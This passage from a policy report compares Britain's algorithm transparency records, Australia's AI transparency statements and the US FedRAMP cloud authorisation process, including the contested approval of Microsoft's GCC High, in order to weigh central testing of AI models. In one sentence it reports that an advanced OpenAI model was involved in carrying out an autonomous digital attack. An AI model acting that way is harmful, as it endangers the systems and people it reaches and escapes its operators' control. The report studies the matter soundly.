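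The condition was also weak. It applied only to spending rated high for risk and importance or labelled "control". A department could satisfy it by showing how it planned to publish a record, and one that answered "no" had to explain why but would not be rejected automatically. A stricter rule would have been difficult because a record becomes compulsory only when a tool reaches its pilot, and much of the approval process came before that.

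At least 96 of the 155 records appeared after May 2025, and the condition was in force for most of that period, so it could have mattered more in those later months. But many of the records described tools that departments were already using, which need no new spending approval until they are changed or renewed. The government had also set a deadline. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had departments list their tools and committed to having records published by the end of 2025 for everything listed as of March that year. GDS's *Working in the open* reports that departments met the deadline and that GDS began offering public bodies tailored help in July. GDS's accounts of the rollout describe the listing exercise, the phases and the support, but do not mention the spending condition.

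Some organisations published records although neither requirement applied to them. Ten of the 36 records that GDS described as recent in May 2025 came from councils and devolved administrations, including one for a Camden Council tool that spots tenants falling behind on rent.

The increase seems to be mostly the result of a political commitment with a deadline and a central team to follow up. Ministers made that commitment publicly in the 2024 mandate and again in a January 2025 plan for digital government. The spending condition may have prompted some records for new projects, but the published totals don't separate new tools from old ones. The flat count from June to November 2026 is poor evidence of whether removing the controls had an effect, because the count rose by 30 in the months around their removal and the main deadline had already passed.

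The government's compliance claim is also narrower than it sounds. Departments drew up the lists themselves, and the end-of-2025 commitment excluded their arm's-length bodies and any tools that departments started using after March 2025.

### What enforces the duty now

Publishing the records is still mandatory. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the standard was in a "phased mandatory rollout", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Each department has a named contact responsible for finding its tools and getting the records written, and a GDS team advises on drafts and uploads them. But the scope policy contains no penalty for a missing record, and GDS can no longer delay the funding.

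The official guidance on the condition still has instructions for teams "going through the spend control process", which no longer exists. Under the Government Digital Service's newer guidance on getting approval for a service, departmental reviewers help teams follow cross-government standards, but the guidance names only two, the Service Standard and the Technology Code of Practice. A reviewer relying on it could overlook the ATRS.

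Two weaker safeguards remain. The Treasury can reimpose controls, though a missing algorithm record seems an unlikely reason to do so. Anyone can also send a freedom of information request, which a department must answer by law, but the requester has to suspect that the tool exists. The Act covers only information the department already holds, so a request cannot force anyone to write a record.

### Australia's statements, with no money attached

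Australia introduced a similar duty at almost the same time but never linked it to spending approval. Under a policy run by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), most federal departments and agencies had to publish an AI transparency statement by February 2025. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and government bodies with a separate corporate status are only encouraged to take part. Each statement covers a whole agency in general terms, which takes much less work than writing a record for every tool.

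In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) of the University of Sydney checked what had happened six months after the deadline. They first searched government websites as a technically able member of the public might, with code that ran Google searches. Then they took a list of federal bodies from Australia's information regulator, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched each site by software and by hand. There was no public list of the bodies that had to comply and no central collection of statements. The DTA later gave them a list of 92 bodies, all of which it apparently regarded as compliant. One was a preventive health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it.

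The researchers found 110 statements, some of them voluntary, but none for 30 other bodies that might fall under the policy, including the Reserve Bank, the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Human Rights Commission. The DTA regarded those 30 as out of scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), so the figure is better read as a dispute about who is covered than as a count of rule-breakers. The published statements were hard to find. The DTA recommends linking to them from a site-wide menu, as agencies do with privacy policies, but very few agencies had done so.

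Fourteen statements said the agency did not use AI, and five more left it unclear whether the agency did. Eleven failed to record that the agency had appointed an official accountable for AI, as the policy requires, and eight of those agencies were using AI. Fourteen did not address human oversight. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the DTA's own wording, which combines several questions. The Treasury, for example, ruled out uses of AI that the public might interact with directly or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". That could mean that the public never interacts with the Treasury's AI, or that it does and a human is involved. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame much of it on the drafting of the standard. One team member coded all the statements, so another reader might have classified the vaguer ones differently.

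The publication rate looks higher in later counts. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker from the Australian National University that checks agencies' websites daily, shows that 112 of 126 agencies had published statements by June 2026. Eleven were exempt and three had not yet published, so compliance among non-exempt agencies was about 97%. The tracker uses a different list of agencies from the Sydney study, so comparing the two can't show whether publication improved. It also shows that many of the statements share the same template language, and it rates the health department's statement 0% bespoke.

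The Australian record suggests that a central agency can get documents published by keeping a list, without a spending veto. Getting informative documents is harder. The British template has an advantage here that doesn't depend on the spending controls, because a form about one tool leaves less room for generalities than a statement about a whole agency.

### Published documents and tested systems

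A complete and honest record can describe a bad tool. In the guidance's school example, the council lists disability among the sensitive information in its data but measures fairness only for sex and religion. Software that regularly gave disabled children worse school places could score above 0.85 on both. The GDS team would review only the draft record, since nothing in the published process involves running the tool.

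Publication lets other people ask questions. Research for the standard found that members of the public seldom look for this kind of information but like the idea of specialists scrutinising it for them, according to the Open Government Partnership. A disability charity that read the school record could ask about the missing measure, but it would have to find the record first, and the council would not have to do anything in response. GDS reviewed the published records in March 2026 to see how well they increased public understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether the tools work.

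Records also go out of date. Chakraborty, in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, groups the ATRS with the paperwork that British departments complete before deployment and proposes continuous checks on the live system. Updates can be slow, as in Australia. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, the department left its February 2025 statement in place until August 2026. The new version, written in March, names SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports, as the one AI system the public deals with directly. Australia's information regulator stated until October 2026 that it did not use AI, then disclosed uses including summarising documents for regulatory cases. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows that the revised text went online with "XXXXX" in place of the date.

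Neither country's document is a way of reporting incidents. The British template has a section for risks and mitigations but none for incidents that have already happened. Australia's revised policy of December 2025 requires more. Agencies must set up clear processes for handling AI incidents, give staff and the public ways to report safety concerns, and carry out yearly impact assessments of the uses it covers. They need not describe any of this in their transparency statements, though some have done so. The social services department added a progress table in February 2026, and APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* shows most of the items as "in development", with due dates running to December.

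## FedRAMP, the United States' cloud authorisation programme

Unlike Britain's algorithm records and Australia's transparency statements, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) requires testing, but only of cloud services and only for security. For more than a decade, a cloud service has had to pass a FedRAMP assessment before a federal agency can put data into it. The rule also covers chat assistants such as ChatGPT, because they run in the cloud.

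The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would stop repeating each other's security checks. OMB told all agencies to use the programme by June 2014, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. A central test of AI models would probably need much the same administrative system, so FedRAMP's record is a fair guide to how it might work.

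### From security plan to public listing

A firm that wants to sell American benefits agencies a voice assistant like the one DWP wants must first work out the service's impact level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *Cloud Security* (2024) that the level depends on how much harm would follow if the service's data leaked, if someone corrupted the data or if the service went down. Higher levels require more security controls, such as rules on encryption.

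| Level until May 2026 | Class since May 2026 | Harm from a security failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | New entry class for suppliers that plan to move up |
| Low | B | Limited |
| Moderate | C | Serious |
| High | D | Severe or catastrophic |

Moderate is the usual level, accounting for 76% of the largest agencies' authorisations in April 2023. FedRAMP now calls its finding a "certification" because people confused it with the separate authorisation that each agency issues, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

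The firm then writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control, and hires an accredited assessor to test the controls. The assessor writes a report, and the firm draws up a schedule for fixing any weaknesses it identifies.

Assessors have a reason to be lenient because the suppliers they assess choose and pay them. GAO did not report any assessor going easy on a client, but its interviews suggest how this could happen. Two suppliers complained that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, and one said the interpretation could make a large difference to its costs. Another supplier had trouble finding an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. FedRAMP accredits the assessors, and in 2023 it planned to start checking whether they used qualified staff. Under the 2026 rules, a supplier remains responsible for the accuracy of its security package even when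 it hires someone else to work on it (FedRAMP 2026).

Next, the firm needs an agency to sponsor it. The sponsor reviews the package and, if it accepts the remaining risk, signs an authority to operate, which formally permits the agency to use the service. Some suppliers used to go instead to a board of the chief information officers of GSA and the defence and homeland security departments, but that route has closed.

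GSA's FedRAMP office reviews the package only after the sponsor has signed, then lists the service on a public website called the Marketplace. At least one agency has therefore decided to use the service before the central review begins, and a refusal would disrupt that agency's work. This problem also arose in the disputed approval of Microsoft's GCC High cloud.

Other agencies can now reuse the package. Each still signs its own authority to operate, but it uses the existing test results instead of commissioning new ones. In April 2023 the Marketplace had 300 authorised services, and the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorisations, about five per service. The supplier must keep sending security reports, such as the results of scans for known weaknesses, and the agencies must keep reading them. FedRAMP calls this continuous monitoring.

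### What an authorisation costs

GAO asked six agencies and 13 suppliers what FedRAMP authorisation cost them. Few had tracked their actual spending, so most of the figures are estimates. Agencies estimated that sponsoring one service cost between $12,000 and $706,000, with nearly all estimates between $69,000 and $400,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022, or around $10 million in total.

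Eight suppliers estimated the cost of getting through the process at between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different expenses. One supplier's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small firm's $3 million included its staff, contractors and infrastructure changes.

The sponsor pays for work that mostly benefits other agencies, which can then reuse the package for much less. Many agencies therefore prefer to wait for another agency to go first. Four suppliers told GAO that they had struggled to find a sponsor, even though agencies said they wanted the product. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. A central AI test that relied on volunteer sponsors would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because far fewer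 agencies have staff who can judge a model.

### Agencies that went round the programme

*Cloud Computing Security* (GAO, 2019) reports that FedRAMP authorisations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, by FedRAMP's own count. GAO also surveyed the 24 largest agencies, all of which replied, and 83 cloud suppliers, of which 47 replied. Fifteen agencies said they also used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. One of them used 90 unauthorised services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Seven agencies said they used only authorised services, and two did not answer the question.

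The suppliers reported much the same. Thirty-one of the 47 said agencies had used their unauthorised services during fiscal 2017, and one counted 30 such services. The suppliers that replied may not be typical, but they had little reason to invent this.

The agencies' reasons were mostly practical:

- Two could not find an authorised service that met their unusual needs.
- One said that compliance cost suppliers too much, and that suppliers would not pay for it unless they expected enough federal customers.
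- One had issued its own authorisation because the supplier was taking so long to get through FedRAMP.
- One regarded some of its services as private clouds, which are exempt if a single organisation uses them entirely inside federal buildings. It said it had checked them against FedRAMP's requirements anyway.

FedRAMP officials added that some agencies misunderstood the process or gave it a low priority. Treasury and VA later told GAO that some of their unauthorised services dated from before FedRAMP existed. Agencies needed services that had no authorised version yet, and nobody stopped them from using unauthorised ones. None of this suggests that they were hiding something dangerous.

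OMB could have stopped agencies from using unauthorised cloud services. In 2019, GAO found that OMB was neither monitoring compliance nor holding agencies to account, and recommended that it do both. OMB started asking agencies for quarterly reports in fiscal 2023. Nine agencies reported using unauthorised services, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. By January 2024, OMB and GSA had designed a process for following up these reports but had not fully implemented it.

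The fall from 15 to nine in the number of agencies reporting unauthorised services is weak evidence of progress. In 2019 GAO kept the agencies' answers anonymous, whereas the later reports went to OMB, which sets the rule. Fourteen agencies reported that they used only authorised services, and the Defense Department reported separately because its data is classified. VA and Treasury are not among the nine, so they must be among the fourteen, yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorised services. They may have stopped by then, or their reports may have been incomplete, since GAO found that OMB had not made sure the reports were accurate.

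FedRAMP has been stricter with suppliers than OMB has been with agencies. In July 2026 FedRAMP emailed the security contact for every authorised service to check that someone would answer. It got replies for 652 services, sent several reminders over a week for the other ten, and then began revoking those ten authorisations. Checking that someone answers an email is much easier than checking a security plan, but FedRAMP did act when suppliers failed. It can enforce its rules on suppliers because they lose customers if they lose their listing, whereas an agency that ignores the programme keeps its service and its budget.

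The assessment can also come late in a purchase. In July 2026 VA told its buyers not to require existing FedRAMP certification from firms bidding for cloud contracts. Suppliers instead submit their security documents after they win (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This sensibly opens the competition to firms that could not find a sponsor, but VA will see the security evidence only after it has chosen a supplier, when rejecting that supplier is harder.

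### Monitoring eight systems after approval

In *Cybersecurity* (June 2026), GAO examined continuous monitoring at VA, the State Department, the Department of Transportation and the Small Business Administration. It chose the four at random, two with many cloud authorisations and two with few, after excluding agencies it had recently audited. It then compared each agency's documents on two of its cloud systems with federal guidance.

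Only three of the eight systems had full continuous monitoring, two run by Transportation and one by State. VA had written rules for collecting audit logs, which record who did what on a system, but could not show that it was collecting the logs. The Small Business Administration had not reviewed the supplier's security reports for one of its systems, and its security plan for that system was unsigned.

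Eight systems are too few to support a government-wide figure, and GAO does not offer one. It also judged the agencies on their paperwork, so an agency that did the work without documenting it would have scored badly. State's officials attributed one gap to a reorganisation that moved the responsible team. Still, an agency that can't produce a single review of its supplier's reports has probably not been reading them closely.

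The same audit found that only three of the eight systems had complete plans for responding to security incidents. The contracts were somewhat better, and those for five systems defined the performance the agency expected, how to measure it and what would happen if the supplier fell short. For one of its systems, VA pointed the auditors to websites with general wording and could not show them an agreement of its own.

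Agencies seem to be better at getting the authorisation, the visible part of the process, than at the routine work that follows. For AI, the routine work matters more, because a supplier can change a model much more often than an agency renews an authorisation.

### The 20x redesign

FedRAMP (2025) said that by late 2024 the programme was "operating in crisis", having authorised little more than 350 services in 13 years. Final authorisation took over a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the coming year. A new supplier could expect to spend two to three years on the whole process, if it could find a sponsor at all. Many suppliers had built separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP thought were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

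In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. The old process relied on long written descriptions of security controls. Under 20x, suppliers report against measurable outcomes called "Key Security Indicators", and their systems produce much of the evidence automatically. For example, instead of describing how it controls staff logins, a supplier might provide a regularly updated figure for the share of accounts with strong login protection. FedRAMP's office can also authorise a service directly, so the supplier doesn't need a sponsor.

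The new rules also give suppliers more freedom. Suppliers largely choose and justify their own security methods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. They can change their products without approval for each change, provided they tell their government customers about significant ones.

FedRAMP tested the redesign in two pilots before opening it to everyone. By September 2025, the first had produced 12 Low authorisations from 26 submissions. A government shutdown delayed the second pilot, at Moderate level, until November. It received 14 qualifying submissions, and the first authorisations came on 6 March 2026. FedRAMP released the full rules in June 2026. They become mandatory for everyone in January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process in June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

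The AI search company Perplexity received the first Moderate-equivalent authorisation under the full rules, as Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. By early November 2026, nearly 100 more products had started the process, including one from Anthropic. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely but admitted it lacked the data to show this. Outsiders can't easily check either, because the Marketplace stopped publishing reuse figures in July.

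### Faster approvals with fewer people

FedRAMP lost most of its staff during this redesign. Its headcount fell from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that headcount had been as low as 20 that July, and that the budget had dropped from $22 million to $11 million, with $10 million planned for the following year. FedRAMP hoped to grow to 43 people but called hiring its biggest risk. It was advertising for security engineers again in May 2026.

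In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorisations and cleared its backlog, partly by moving nearly all its staff onto the queue and dropping most other work. It also changed the final review, in which reviewers stopped trying to remove all risk from a service and began checking that agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves.

That change may well have been right, since the old reviews kept useful products waiting for years. But some of the extra speed came from the centre checking less and leaving more to the agencies, and GAO's audit of eight systems suggests that several agencies were not ready for this. The number of authorisations doesn't measure whether the services are more or less secure.

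The programme also depends heavily on a few people. Companies apply to its fast track for AI services by emailing FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman. In August 2026 GSA put him on leave after he commented on the hiring preference for veterans, then reinstated him a few weeks later (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*).

### The fast track for AI chat services

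FedRAMP opened this fast track on 18 August 2025, for chat assistants that federal staff would use routinely. GSA (2025) described its purpose as speeding up the government's adoption of AI. To get priority, a service had to meet five criteria, which FedRAMP (2025) published:

1. It has the features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and control over what each user can do.
2. It keeps customers' data separate, and anything a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
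3. At least five of the largest agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's central catalogue.
5. It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorisation within two months of acceptance.

These are reasonable tests of whether a product is secure and popular enough to get priority, but none of them concerns what the assistant tells people. A supplier didn't have to report how often its model invents facts, or whether it had tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

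In early September 2025 ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November. On 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after joining the list, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had reached Moderate for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the platform that lets agencies build its models into their own software. That was much quicker than the old process. It was slower than the two-month criterion might suggest, but that criterion did not specify Moderate. Each agency still had to decide whether to use the service.

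OpenAI said in April that agencies could use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, through the authorised service. By early August, agencies could also use the newer GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came weeks after one of the advanced models was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack.

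The models reached agencies through an existing authorisation because FedRAMP authorises the service around a model. This makes sense for security, because most of the evidence about the service still holds if the new model runs on the same servers, behind the same logins. But a new version can be better at some tasks and worse or riskier at others. The fast-track criteria did not require anyone to find out how GPT-5.6 would behave when an agency clerk asks it to summarise a letter, and the attack may tell us little about this.

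### What the assessment leaves out

FedRAMP assesses whether a service protects the information that agencies put into it. For the voice assistant, an assessor would check whether outsiders could access the recordings of claimants' calls, whether the firm fixes known weaknesses promptly and whether the service can recover from a failure. FedRAMP also covers data integrity, meaning protection against tampering. If the model gives a claimant the wrong deadline, that is not an integrity failure in this sense, because nobody altered the data.

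So the voice assistant could pass at the Moderate level and still misroute some groups of callers more often than others. Its security package would contain hundreds of pages about the system, but no information on how well it understood people with strong accents.

Incident reporting has the same limit. In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed deadlines for reporting security incidents of between one hour and one business day for suppliers of Moderate services, and at most one hour for suppliers of High services, according to Mondaq's *Leveling Up* (2026). These deadlines are much tighter than the 72 hours in GSA's language-model clause, but they too would not apply to an assistant that misdirected callers without a security breach.

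Some AI risks overlap with security. If a caller could trick the assistant into reading out another person's record, an assessor would have good reason to treat that as a security weakness. Security assessment leaves a larger gap on accuracy, fairness and dangerous capabilities.

### Adding model tests

FedRAMP already has much of what a central model test would need. Suppliers submit evidence in a standard form, agencies reuse it, and a public list shows who has passed. The 20x format also suits AI better than the old one, because a supplier could run a fixed set of tests each time it changed the model and send the scores with its security data to keep the evidence current. FedRAMP can also press suppliers to meet new requirements, since those that don't adopt the 2026 rules will lose their certification.

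Model behaviour doesn't carry over between agencies as well as security does. Encryption that works for the Treasury also works for the Department of Agriculture, but a model that summarises farm-grant applications accurately might still misread benefit claims. A central test would therefore suit general questions, such as how easily users can get a model to help with a cyberattack, and each agency would have to test the model on its own task.

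FedRAMP already divides work this way. Each package contains a document that lists which security controls belong to the supplier and which to the agency. GAO reviewed ten systems at four agencies for its 2019 audit, and all ten had the document. But the agencies had properly summarised their test results for only three, and GSA had left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. If agencies did their share of the model testing as patchily, a central pass would give them more confidence than it should.

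Someone would also have to choose the tests. Under FedRAMP's current approach, suppliers would largely define their own, and a company could pick tests on which its model does well. FedRAMP would do better to set the tests itself and keep some of them secret, but that would take people who understand model evaluation, and the office has struggled to hire even security engineers. It could borrow evaluators from elsewhere in government or pay outside ones, though the old conflict of interest would return if suppliers paid the evaluators.

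The legal basis is also uncertain. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law to secure cloud services, so OMB or Congress would probably have to broaden its purpose before it could reject a product for giving inaccurate answers. Even then, FedRAMP would not cover a model that an agency downloaded and ran entirely on its own premises. AI policies have also been less durable than the core programme. FedRAMP withdrew an earlier framework for prioritising emerging technology in January 2025, days after President Trump revoked a set of his predecessor's orders.

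A more modest version seems feasible. FedRAMP could require suppliers to publish the results of a few standard tests for each model version, with no pass mark. Agencies would get comparable information about products they are already considering, and FedRAMP would not have to decide what counts as safe enough. This would probably do less to keep bad products out than a pass mark would, since a busy agency might never read the scores.

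FedRAMP's standard can act as an upper limit as well as a minimum. Under the draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency may not impose extra security requirements on a certified service unless its head, or someone acting for the head, finds a demonstrable need. The restriction exists for a good reason, since suppliers had to meet different demands from different customers. It covers only security, so an agency could presumably still ask for accuracy or bias tests in its contract. But if FedRAMP added a weak test of whether users can manipulate a model, an agency that wanted a stronger one might first need its head's approval.

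## The authorisation of Microsoft's GCC High cloud

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government work. Agencies use it for data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm, the top level on FedRAMP's scale. FedRAMP authorised it in December 2024, although its reviewers had spent most of the previous five years trying and failing to find out how the product protects that data. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported this in March 2026, drawing on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. FedRAMP had the power to refuse authorisation throughout, but by the end its reviewers felt they couldn't use it.

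### Nearly five years of review

The Justice Department was the first to authorise GCC High. It holds court and law enforcement records, and its rules barred non-US citizens from helping to run its IT systems without a waiver. Its specialists thought GCC High would meet this requirement. Microsoft hired an outside assessor, the department did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the deputy chief information officer, approved it. She soon deployed it across the department.

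GCC High reached FedRAMP's reviewers that April. They asked for data flow diagrams, which show the path data takes between servers and where the system encrypts it. Suppose an email passes through six servers and one of them decrypts it to scan for viruses. Hackers would target that server, and a reviewer can't check its defences without knowing which one it is.

Microsoft said drawing this for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption starts and stops. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it wanted, and Microsoft sent more partial answers. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer said. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

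In the summer of 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper sister product, which FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had its backing to stand firm. In October he ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted an authorisation. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. Those hours amount to about 12 weeks' work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so the review was probably waiting on someone for most of that time.

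The Justice Department then took Microsoft's side. At a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the department. Two people who attended said that Rogers, by then the chief information officer, backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team put the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. It got through only Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. The team concluded that it could not be confident about the system's overall security, but that a refusal would hurt agencies already using the product and authorising it with conditions was "better value". FedRAMP authorised it with conditions on 26 December 2024.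 In a cover report, FedRAMP warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

### Why refusal became too expensive

Refusing to authorise GCC High would have disrupted one department in April 2020, but several agencies and part of the defence industry by 2024. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High to firms such as Boeing as meeting them. When the review stalled, some contractors worried about losing their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

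Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and the "in process" listing on FedRAMP's Marketplace served as free advertising. But the product's growing adoption provided no further information about its encryption.

A reviewer in this position has to weigh the harm a product might do if it stays against the disruption of removing it. The disruption of removing GCC High grew with every customer and was easy to see. The possible harm also grew, because more sensitive data was at stake, but the reviewers could not estimate it without the missing documents. In meetings, people usually give more weight to a visible disruption than to an unknown harm.

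Microsoft could sell the product during the review, so slow answers hurt it less than they would have hurt a firm waiting for its first sale. That doesn't show it was stalling on purpose. Bergin complained to a Justice official that the delay was holding the product back in the market, and two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map systems built on decades-old code. But the delay helped Microsoft either way, because the product gained customers who had their own reasons to want it approved. Rogers would have had to answer for any serious hack of a product that FedRAMP had never authorised. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" with the decisions on GCC High.

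FedRAMP probably had its best chance to refuse in 2020 or 2021, when Microsoft had already failed to supply what FedRAMP asked for and few agencies would have had to move. Conrad's refusal in 2023 still had some effect, since it got senior people involved and the eventual authorisation came with conditions, which Microsoft says it has met. But the reviewers never got their diagrams. FedRAMP was much firmer in July 2026 with the ten suppliers that didn't answer its emails, probably because much less depended on them.

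### Microsoft's defence and GSA's reply

Microsoft's main defence is that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Bergin called the requests a "rock fetching exercise", in which the other side rejects each rock without saying which one it wants. The company also says it found other ways to provide the information.

In a draft guide from July 2021, FedRAMP (2021) told suppliers to mark on each data flow diagram everywhere that encryption protects federal data and everywhere it doesn't, and to state whether the encryption software had passed the government's validation tests. The draft listed common mistakes, such as leaving out whether the system encrypts data in transit. In separate instructions for the first meeting with an agency, FedRAMP required suppliers to follow its diagram guidance.

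Microsoft is still partly right. The draft came out 15 months after GCC High arrived, and Mondaq's *Third Time's the Charm* shows that FedRAMP was still consulting on the guidance at version three. The 2021 draft also specified what a diagram should contain, but not how much detail to show for a product with dozens of interlocking parts. FedRAMP has since told assessors to stop enforcing "ghost rules", requirements that nobody can find on its website, which suggests that Microsoft was not the only supplier to encounter them.

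The 2024 review is harder for Microsoft to explain. The new team had dropped the diagrams, so the dispute about how to draw them no longer mattered, yet the team reached much the same conclusion as the old one. Microsoft says it never received that feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". Several reviewers spoke anonymously and had reputations to protect, but the October 2023 email and the 2024 summary, both written at the time, support their account. Both teams mostly showed how little of GCC High they could see, which does not establish that it was unsafe.

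GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High. It defended FedRAMP in general terms, saying that the programme now has stronger oversight and that its job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. The 2024 team found that gaps in Microsoft's documentation impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions, so GCC High did badly by that narrower standard too. The cover report listed what was missing, but it left agencies to get answers that FedRAMP had failed to get in almost five years, and many agencies have less expertise than FedRAMP.

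In 2025, Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service its government systems, including GCC High, despite the department's citizenship rule. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had the same problem with its own Microsoft systems and sent the company a "letter of concern". By then, the publicity had led Microsoft to promise to stop the practice for Defense Department work, which the review had not done.

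### Assessors who work for the supplier

Bergin had a better argument about the assessors. He said FedRAMP decides which firms may do assessments, so if it doesn't trust their answers, it should take that up with them. Officially, the assessor had recommended GCC High.

Microsoft first used Coalfire as its assessor and then replaced it with Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them.

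FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns in confidence because it knew they might not criticise a paying client in writing. Some warnings reached the reviewers this way, but an agency deciding whether to use the product would have seen only the favourable report. FedRAMP also decided that Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in a loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

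GSA says that professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations have no inherent conflict of interest, and that they should record problems as formal findings. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so the arrangement isn't unusual. But FedRAMP's use of a private channel suggests that assessors did not feel free to write everything down.

FedRAMP tightened some of this in rules it published in June 2026. The rules bar a firm from assessing a service within two years of advising the supplier on it, and permanently exclude any assessor that loses its recognition twice (FedRAMP, 2026). Under the *Independent Verification and Validation* rules, assessors no longer recommend for or against a service that applies directly to FedRAMP without a sponsoring agency, so its supplier can't argue, as Bergin did, that the assessor has already approved the product. When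 an agency sponsors the service, assessors still make full recommendations in most cases.

Suppliers still pay their assessors. FedRAMP could instead charge suppliers a fee and assign the assessor itself, though this would add work for a very small office. An AI developer that picked and paid its own evaluator could likewise replace it the following year.

### A chatbot that staff already use

The lesson for AI purchases is that the threat to refuse a product weakens once agencies have adopted it, and weakens more if the product is hard to replace. In 2025 GSA negotiated introductory prices for several assistants. According to ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), agencies could use ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Suppose an agency gives one of these assistants to 5,000 staff to draft letters and summarise documents, and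 a year later a new central test finds that it often invents benefit rules.

Refusal would still be credible here. Staff would complain and lose their saved prompts and chat histories, but they could move to a rival product within weeks. GSA made this easier by negotiating with several suppliers at once. The supplier might also fix the fault quickly, since retraining a model is often faster than untangling decades-old code.

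If an agency had connected an AI assistant to its case files and phone lines, and moved the staff who answered calls to other jobs, removing the assistant would leave callers without an answer. The central body would then be in the position FedRAMP was in with GCC High, and it would probably approve the assistant with conditions and a warning.

A discounted offer can make an agency dependent on a vendor without anyone deciding that it should be. ProPublica compares the AI deals with a free security upgrade that Microsoft offered to federal customers after a series of cyberattacks. Once agencies had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor was costly, and they had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request. Low prices also weaken controls that apply only above a spending threshold, because a $1 purchase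 falls below nearly all such thresholds.

Pilots are still worth running, because a department can't learn how a model handles the department's callers without letting some of them use it. A pilot becomes dangerous when it has no size limit and no end date.

### Reviews, expiry dates and deadlines

Microsoft has kept adding to GCC High. Its data-analytics platform, Fabric, was due to become generally available there from October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*). FedRAMP did not present its 2026 rules as a response to the GCC High case, but they do affect the order of events that caused the trouble.

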